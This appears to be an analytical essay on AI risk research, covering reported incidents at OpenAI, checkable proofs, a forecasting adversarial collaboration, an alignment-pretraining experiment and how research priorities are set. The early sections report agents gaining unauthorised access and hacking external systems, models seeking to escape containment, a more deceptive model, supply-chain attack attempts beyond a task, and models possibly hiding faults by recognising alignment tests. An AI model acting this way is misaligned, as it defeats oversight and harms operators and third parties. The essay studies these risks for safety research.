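Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1% chance of starting to cheat on its own. In a team of 50, the chance that at least one cheats is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. If its teammates then copied it, cheating that was rare in laboratory tests could become common in real use. How far it spread would depend on which agents could see one another's work. Developers could limit that access, but the agents would then be somewhat less useful as a team.

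### Repair or concealment at OpenAI

OpenAI had several early warning signs in 2026. On 19 July, during a hacking evaluation, an agent used its peers' work to gain unauthorised access to the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI later published a report on the breach. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had reasoned and worked together. Both incidents favour scenarios in which AI misbehaves visibly before it can cause a catastrophe, though such warnings help only if somebody acts on them.

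In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that early in September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

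According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for ways out of containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

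On this record, visible failures led mostly to disclosure and some repair. In the 2025 argument over *The Problem*, Yudkowsky complained that no company had stopped developing new models until it had a remedy. OpenAI has since stopped twice, for two weeks or less each time, and has withheld a model it could have sold. These responses are evidence against the scenario in which companies miss or ignore every warning sign until a takeover.

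It is much less clear what OpenAI repaired. Anyone with access can test whether a training run can reach the internet or how long a halt takes, but a tendency to deceive is harder to test for. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done better than the shelved model because OpenAI made it more honest, or because it had become better at recognising alignment tests. Anthropic has already shown with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a perfect score can hide some misbehaviour. Developers who keep training or selecting models until they pass may end up with models that hide misbehaviour, even if the developers hide nothing themselves.

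Outside testers provide one check on a developer's own tests. OpenAI had praised the earlier GPT-6 Astra for "respecting task boundaries", but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which the model overstepped its task. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other programs depend on. Gooding also describes gaps in the monitoring. The article appeared on the blog of a security company, which has a commercial reason to stress such dangers, but the episode suggests that OpenAI's own tests had not covered everything.

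Companies also respond to some warnings by adding safeguards and carrying on. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so it expanded the testing of its safeguards. That may be sensible, but it relies on the safeguards working as well as the tests suggest.

Anthropic's redactions are a different kind of concealment because they hide how fast capabilities are advancing, which affects how much warning the public gets. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Anthropic's reason is that the details would speed up its competitors. That is also a safety argument, so the aim of warning the public conflicts with the aim of not helping competitors move faster.

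Outsiders would have to track a known fault across several generations of models to tell whether it is fixed or only hidden. They would need to observe each model in situations that look nothing like the developer's tests, and preferably examine its internals for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. The fix is probably real if the fault becomes rarer in ordinary use as well as in tests. If it disappears only in tests, the danger remains and the tests no longer reveal it.

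### Proofs that a computer can check

AI's clearest research achievements are in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows under an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's models produced in one batch.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had worked through and understood it.

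Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they wanted to prove. Once they have, they can rely on an accepted proof even if the AI that wrote it is careless, overconfident or hostile.

### The value of a good checker

Results in AI research are more mixed. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI estimates its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Programs can test much of that code automatically, so ease of checking can't be the only thing that determines how well agents do.

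How easily an AI's work can be checked probably matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. How well people can check an AI's answers also determines how much they can use them.

Suppose that an AI gets a hard problem right in 1% of attempts. With a perfect checker, 500 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one correct answer, and the checker will find it. Now suppose that the checker always accepts correct answers but also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

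$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $f$ at 10%, only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts don't raise that share, because right and wrong answers increase in proportion. After 500 attempts, researchers would have about five correct answers and about fifty wrong ones that passed the check. Reducing $f$ to 1% raises the correct share to about half. For work that is hard to check, better checking can therefore help more than a lot of extra AI labour.

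Training that rewards answers for getting past the checker would tend to raise $f$, and so produce more of the slop that Wentworth fears.

### Tests closer to alignment research

OpenAI's plans assume that AI systems skilled at AI research will also be able to do alignment research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that system could also work on alignment. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

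Models looked weakest at those judgements in METR's November tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a common kind of safety research. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

METR's staff may have been strict judges, and models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Still, using AI to align its successors requires AI that can notice when an evaluation measures the wrong thing or an argument has a gap.

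The evidence better supports plans that start with the checkable parts of alignment research, as Carlsmith suggests. AI could speed up training probes or searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, where experiments quickly show whether a method works. Formal theory might benefit even more. For example, the proof assistant Lean could check Thornley's shutdown theorems, but it could not establish whether a particular model satisfies their conditions. That takes experiments on the model and a judgement about whether the results will still hold when it is more capable.

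A better test would use alignment questions that researchers have already answered but whose answers they haven't published. Some of the questions should have a tempting wrong answer. People and AI would work on the same questions. Experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them, then repeat the main experiments. If AI claims held up as often as human ones, the case for handing research over to AI would be much stronger. If AI kept proving theorems but its conclusions about alignment failed to replicate, researchers would need either better ways of checking its work or more time. Even a good result would leave some doubt about questions that concern superintelligence, because people have no verified answers to those questions to test against.

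## Whether stating assumptions changes minds

New evidence about AI improves research plans only if researchers revise their expectations about the future in response. Stating those expectations in advance should help, because researchers can then tell when they were wrong. The most detailed evidence on whether it does comes from a study of two groups whose estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of 250.

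### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

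The institute recruited 22 people with sharply different views on AI risk. The eleven sceptics had each put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%.

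The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, arguing on a private forum and meeting in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

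The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The discussion achieved less than even these small changes suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, and a fourth gave no reason. The project itself may have influenced the other two. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the group's average fell slightly.

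Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he saw no evidence the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tested this, but the first 50 to 100 hours give little reason to expect agreement.

### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250, and everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of the most promising. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

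Rosenberg and colleagues scored a crux by how much a person should expect to learn from it. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her current 20% (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%), because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

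The score measures how much of Alice's uncertainty the answer would remove. A probability $x$ carries uncertainty

$$h(x) = -x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)$$

which is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. Write $p$ for Alice's present estimate, $c$ for the chance that the event happens, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ for her estimates afterwards if it does or doesn't. The answer then removes this share of her uncertainty:

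$$\frac{h(p) - c\,h(p_1) - (1-c)\,h(p_0)}{h(p)}$$

For Alice, this comes to about 2%, which is comparable to the concerned group's best cruxes. Because the measure uses logarithms, a sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as having changed their mind more than someone who moves from 15% to 18%.

A crux can score badly even if it would change someone's estimate a lot, because it may be unlikely to happen. The median sceptic said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave only about a 0.2% chance of this happening by 2030. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think such a large increase is likely, because a more than 10% chance of ending up above 1% would already imply a present estimate above 0.1%.

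Some familiar topics scored zero for the median person on both sides. One was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued at length about growth, but many participants saw no clear link between growth of this size and catastrophe. Some pointed out that America had grown this fast in the late 1990s. Whether growth would exceed 15% in a single year before 2070 was very informative for the concerned group but almost uninformative for the sceptics.

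### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They are 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds the abilities, Blake will move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap will grow to about 30.3 points. If it doesn't, they will move to 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap will shrink to 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is then

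$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

points, about one point less than before. The institute's logarithmic score gives a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

So the expected agreement comes from nothing alarming happening. Suppose some discovery is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. Someone who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe should move to about 77%, and someone who starts at 0.1% should move to about 1%. Both have responded correctly, and they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would take them to about 3% and 0.01%, leaving them about 3 points apart.

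Rational people can stay this far apart if they start from different beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about people who start from identical beliefs and reason correctly. If they all know one another's current estimates, and know that they all know them, the estimates must be the same. The paper calls the premise of identical starting beliefs problematic, and in this study the starting beliefs were clearly very different. The sceptics began from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

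The participants agreed on more than is clear from their headline figures. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

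These dates show that the two sides pictured very different futures. The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take centuries more to take over from people, an extremely slow takeoff. The concerned group expected the whole change within a few decades. The project uncovered an assumption that the argument about risk depended on, but this barely changed anyone's estimate.

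### The forecasts so far

Most of the institute's questions will resolve in 2030, but some early results are available. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI did it in 2025, so both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

The dangerous-abilities crux has not been resolved. OpenAI's agents have since broken into computer systems without permission, so the sceptics' 1% estimate now looks too low, but the question requires more than a break-in. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the question's criteria could be much harder to meet than the others, because running a leading model on new hardware would take a team of human engineers. The two sides might therefore disagree about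 whether a given incident had resolved the crux.

The participants were also bad at predicting how their own beliefs would change. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention. The concerned group was asked how likely catastrophe would be if there were incidents in which AI killed people. Their median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought. After about an hour it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the incidents didn't happen. Perhaps the extra time let them consider how society would react.

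A single probability can also hide why a person is unsure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one face certainly has a star and three others may have one. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and thinking about it longer won't narrow that range. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind. If so, two people who both say 20% may need quite different evidence to change their minds, and a crux score calculated from their probabilities could be much less precise than it looks.

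### Beliefs about risk and choices about research

None of this directly tests whether stating assumptions helps alignment researchers choose their work. The institute deliberately picked people whose views were far apart and measured their beliefs about catastrophe. Two alignment researchers can both put the risk at 20% and still disagree about whether to study neural networks or agents in general. A researcher who learns that takeoff will probably be slow may also drop a project without changing their estimate of the risk.

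The project suggests that people can locate a disagreement without resolving it. Scholars in other fields report something similar. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. They usually came away understanding the problem better, but with no clear winner. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some said they now knew when their opponent's theory worked and when their own did. The sample included only people who had finished a collaboration, so the results probably make the method look better than it is.

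Those scholars could run experiments together, which the participants in the AI project could not. New evidence may be what changes minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot answered people's specific reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. But conspiracy theories concern past events, so there are facts to check, while nobody has such facts about AI in 2060.

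Arguments about AI do at least seem to depend on claims that evidence could support or weaken. In *Why They Disagree*, researchers at the business school INSEAD used several language models to analyse arguments on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, sorting their premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. Speakers who disagreed about extinction differed mainly over causes, in particular whether a complex system's behaviour comes from its design or emerges unplanned. Those who disagreed about jobs differed over whether past theories still apply. Neither group disagreed much about values. Podcast guests may leave out their real reasons, but the result supports looking for cruxes in how people think AI will develop.

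People who are new to the subject change their minds much more easily. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody restrained its development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

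These people had chosen to attend, and a survey straight after a talk can't show whether the effect lasts. Still, the contrast between newcomers and experts fits the results of the 2023 project. If it also holds for alignment research, stating assumptions may matter most to people who are still choosing an agenda, and whoever first explains the subject to them would have a great deal of influence.

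### Reasons found afterwards

One objection is that researchers may choose their work for other reasons and then find a picture of the future that justifies it. Someone who is good at training neural networks, and has colleagues and funding for it, has an obvious motive to believe that advanced AI will be a neural network. If so, changing the stated picture would not change what they work on, because they would find another one to justify the same project.

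The Forecasting Research Institute raises a similar possibility about beliefs in AI risk. These beliefs changed so little after so much discussion that the institute asks how far they come from explicit argument at all. One reader of its summary thought bias was more likely on the concerned side, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another reader suggested a more innocent reason why the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments: anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory to explain it.

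Participants' answers about their peers fit either account. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than following the group. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a field waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a shared view can last a long time without anyone checking it.

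Rationalisation is possible in alignment research. Shorter timelines were only one of the reasons DeepMind's interpretability team gave for changing direction, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered most. But researchers who state their reasons are much easier to correct than those who don't, whatever their motives. For example, if a researcher's method would take longer to develop than their own timeline allows, colleagues can point out the conflict without knowing why the researcher likes the method.

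### Stories that seem more likely once told

Another objection is that describing a future in detail makes it seem more probable than it is. In an experiment published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, although nobody had given them any evidence.

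Imagining scenarios in detail can mislead experts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, describes exercises in which he had people think through different ways Canada might break up or hold together. As they filled in the details, they gave each possibility more weight, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The most open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most because they found it easy to see how each story could come true.

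Anyone who works from a detailed picture of the future risks overestimating how likely it is, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to be true. If a plan depends on five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%.

How people divide a scenario into steps can matter even more. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant who noticed that sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' list gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned participants' list gives about 97%. Which list is right depends on whether a single failure would be enough for disaster or a single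 success would be enough for safety, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

One concerned participant in the project, asked for the sceptics' best arguments, included the point that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a forecast. That seems right, but a story can have other uses. *AI 2027* was as vivid as any scenario in the field and could easily have served mainly to inflate forecasts, yet its writers later moved their own dates back by two to four years. Because the story gave dates, they and others could compare actual progress with its predictions.

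Inflated probabilities are easiest to spot when people write down several rival futures and check that the probabilities add up to 100%. If someone gives fast takeoff 40%, slow takeoff 50% and a long stall 40%, the total is 130%, so at least one estimate is too high. Someone who has pictured only a fast takeoff has no total to check. People with one vivid scenario in mind can probably correct for it by writing down the alternatives and adding up the probabilities.

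A vivid picture also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Their subject is the general public, but researchers can also leave a talk with a much higher estimate of the risk and not change what they work on.

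### Pictures that change what they describe

Predictions about AI can influence the people who build it. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study how science and society shape each other, use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a group's shared vision of a desirable way to live with new technology, which institutions support and express in public. Once people take such a vision for granted, they stop noticing its assumptions.

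*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this idea to *The Intelligence Age* (2024), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both essays present the arrival of artificial general intelligence as the next stage of history and imply that companies like their authors' are needed to guide it. Slower development and different institutions hardly appear in either essay, so neither argues against them. Barkett also draws on research into how promises about technology can attract the money and talent that help make them come true.

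Warnings may narrow the options too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare MIRI's *The Problem* with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that concentrates on AI's present harms. They argue that each kind of story favours certain policies. People who fear extinction call for central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present AI come to see reform as futile. They also argue that all three treat AI's path as already determined. That claim fits *The Problem* badly, since MIRI wrote it to persuade governments that they can halt AI development.

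Both studies interpret a handful of texts, and neither measures how those texts affected readers or policy, as Barkett says explicitly. They show how an image of the future could become self-fulfilling, but not how often this happens. If the harm comes from assumptions people no longer notice, stating them is part of the remedy.

Predictions about AI can fulfil themselves in a more literal way, because language models learn from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed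 AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Many of the situations came from writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The artificial documents covered some of the situations, and the team left the rest out to test whether the effect would spread to them.

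| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about misaligned AI made a model somewhat worse, but only in situations like those in the stories. Stories about aligned AI improved it much more, including in situations the stories didn't cover. Removing text about AI also helped, but far less than adding stories about aligned AI. Many of those stories showed an AI considering the harmful action and then rejecting it.

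All four models then received the same further training to behave as assistants. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. In versions where they added the bad examples later, the harm lasted.

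The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning now used to train leading models. The results still make it plausible that published threat models have some effect on the systems they describe. They give little reason to stop publishing threat models, since developers can add good examples to the training text, and not publishing would keep the warnings from researchers as well as from models.

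### Researchers who changed their work

The best evidence that stated assumptions affect research comes from researchers' own accounts. In 2022, Shlegeris realized that he had been picturing a fast takeoff without noticing, and said this had made him misunderstand his colleagues' work. DeepMind's interpretability team linked its new goals partly to a new view of timelines. After the argument over *The Problem*, a MIRI author agreed that the text needed rewriting, but not that its conclusion was wrong.

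These accounts are more relevant than the 2023 project because they concern research decisions, but they are weaker evidence. People tend to forget the arguments that didn't persuade them, and they can't know what they would have done without the ones that did. Shlegeris's case also shows that a person's work can be slow to reflect a change of belief, since he kept judging proposals by his old view after he had mostly given it up.

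In their exchange about control, Wentworth and Shlegeris found their crux, the danger of scheming by early AI, but Wentworth was content to leave it undebated. That may have been a sensible use of his time, since the 2023 project suggests that further argument without new evidence would probably have changed little.

An experiment could test the effect on research more directly. Organisers of a training programme for new alignment researchers could ask every participant to choose a project, but ask a randomly selected half to first write down how they expect advanced AI to arrive and what would make them choose differently. A year later, judges who didn't know who was in which group could check who had changed direction and whether new evidence justified the change. Newcomers would be the best people to start with, since the Harvard survey suggests that their views are still open. If the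 two groups made equally good decisions, writing down assumptions would be hard to justify as a way of choosing research, even if it made disagreements easier to understand.

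## From stated assumptions to research priorities

A researcher who has written down several possible futures still has to decide what to work on. The standard rule from decision theory weighs each future by its probability. If $p_i$ is the probability of future image $i$, and $d_i$ is the difference a piece of work would make if that image were correct, the work is worth

$$V = \sum_i p_i\, d_i$$

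In the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor apply this rule to the date when advanced AI arrives and call the difference "leverage".

Suppose one project would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.20 percentage points if takeoff is fast and by 0.02 if it is slow, while a second would lower it by 0.05 either way. For someone who gives fast takeoff a 20% chance, the first project's expected reduction is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 0.056 points, slightly more than the second's. The second project is better if the chance of fast takeoff is below one in six. Nobody can estimate such small differences accurately, but the calculation still shows which disagreements matter. Two people who put fast takeoff at 25% and 60% would choose the same project, so they don't need to settle their dispute first.

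### Two stages of risk

One reader who liked the two-stage picture in Wentworth's critique of control added numbers to it. The reader assumed a 10% chance that early transformative AI causes a catastrophe and, if people survive that, a 99% chance that superintelligence causes one. The chance of surviving both is then 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The reader guessed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and that a billion spent on alignment would cut the later risk from 99% to 98%. Control would then raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, while alignment would raise it to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large.

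These guesses treat the two problems as equally tractable, because each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage. It is easiest to see what follows using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. Write $s_k$ for the chance of surviving stage $k$, $L_k$ for its log-odds and $S = s_1 s_2$ for the chance of surviving both. A small increase in $L_k$ raises overall survival at the rate

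$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial L_k} = S\,(1 - s_k)$$

For a small improvement in the odds of survival at one stage, the gain is proportional to the risk at that stage. With risks of 10% and 99%, work on the later stage is therefore worth about ten times as much. The reader's figures give a ratio of 18 because doubling the odds is a large improvement. It almost doubles a 1% chance of survival but raises a 90% chance only to about 95%.

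If the two risks were equal, the gains would be equal too, and the choice would depend on which problem is easier to make progress on. Greenblatt roughly assigns a third of the total risk to the early stage and two thirds to the later one. With that split, the gain from work on the later stage is between two and three times the gain from work on the early stage, whatever the total risk is. Work on the early stage would then be the better choice if it were more than three times as tractable. Greenblatt considers the early stage easier to work on.

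The reader concluded that both fields deserve billions of dollars. On the assumed numbers, this is right in absolute terms, since even control's extra 0.05 percentage points would save an expected four million of the world's eight billion people, at about $250 each. But it doesn't determine how to divide a limited budget. If every further billion kept doubling the odds, alignment should receive nearly all of the first ten billion, because the later risk wouldn't fall to 10% until then. In practice, the most promising projects in a field tend to get funded first, so control should get money much sooner. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* recommends about eight times as much effort on alignment as on control. One critic replied that the ratio should depend on more than the difficulty of control at the critical time.

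### Spreading the work

With fixed numbers, the rule gives a single best project. A whole field has reason to spread its work across projects, because each extra person on the same project usually adds less than the one before. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work under different assumptions, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. Some teams can experiment on present systems in case future AI resembles them, while others work on theory in case it doesn't. Teams can also differ on whether to define a safety concept explicitly or have AI learn it from data, and on whether to expect one unified agent or a system of separately trained parts that check one another.

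Suppose a field has 100 researchers and there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will resemble present systems. Suppose also that each doubling of the number of people preparing for a possibility adds the same benefit if it comes true. The best split is then 80 researchers preparing for familiar systems and 20 for unfamiliar ones. If the split is already 95 to 5, the next person does nearly five times as much good by preparing for unfamiliar systems, even though those are much less likely. Krakovna could similarly value MIRI's research while calling it controversial, because no other group was working from the same combination of assumptions.

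Coverage alone is a weak guide for setting priorities, however. Assumptions can be combined in endless ways, and someone has to judge which combinations are reasonable. Some projects also need a minimum number of people before they produce anything, so a field that spread itself too thinly might finish none of them.

Krakovna listed AI made of separate modules among the neglected possibilities. This possibility looks more relevant now that companies run teams of agents. But agents that are copies of one model share the same blind spots, so they are a poor substitute for separately trained modules.

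### Planning for a world like today's

The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky was trying to decide what to fund, and found that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI develops would do harm under another. In 2022 he suggested starting from the future that is easiest to picture, by assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one and asking what people should do in that case. He called this "nearcasting", after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election if it were held today.

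His own nearcast was about an imaginary company, Magma, which has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models largely on human feedback. It can delay a release for safety by 6 to 24 months without a less careful competitor getting there first. These details let a researcher ask what Magma should do with the extra months, which is much more manageable than asking how to align superintelligence in general.

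Karnofsky argued that advance planning is worth most if transformative AI arrives soon, because a nearcast's assumptions are then most likely to hold and people will have the least time to think. Researchers can also repeat the exercise every few years and see how their recommendations change. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and he identified the weak point of his own as the assumption that the world will have hardly changed a year before transformative AI. That would require a fast takeoff, probably faster than he expected. Because the assumption is explicit, anyone can ask what would change without it.

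Research priorities might change a good deal depending on how transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* compares two paths. On the first, AI rapidly improves itself while the rest of the world stays much the same. It is then especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and preparations for most other upheavals can wait until superintelligent AI can help with them. On the second, AI speeds up the economy first. AI will then be a major political issue before anyone builds AGI, and governments may struggle to keep up. A nearcast is a good guide to the first path but a poor one to the second, where the world will already have been through years of upheaval.

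### Betting on an early arrival

Some researchers would focus on short timelines even if longer ones were more likely, because they think their work would make more difference if AI arrives early. A commenter on the essay *Broad timelines* argues for this focus on the grounds that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, and that it is easier to design measures for a world people can already see. The commenter also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks the reverse is less often true. These arguments matter more to someone who considers early arrival fairly likely, as the commenter does, giving about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

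MacAskill and Taylor of Forethought dispute the conclusion. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six, and would also give people longer to work out what to do. They also estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a rushed transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

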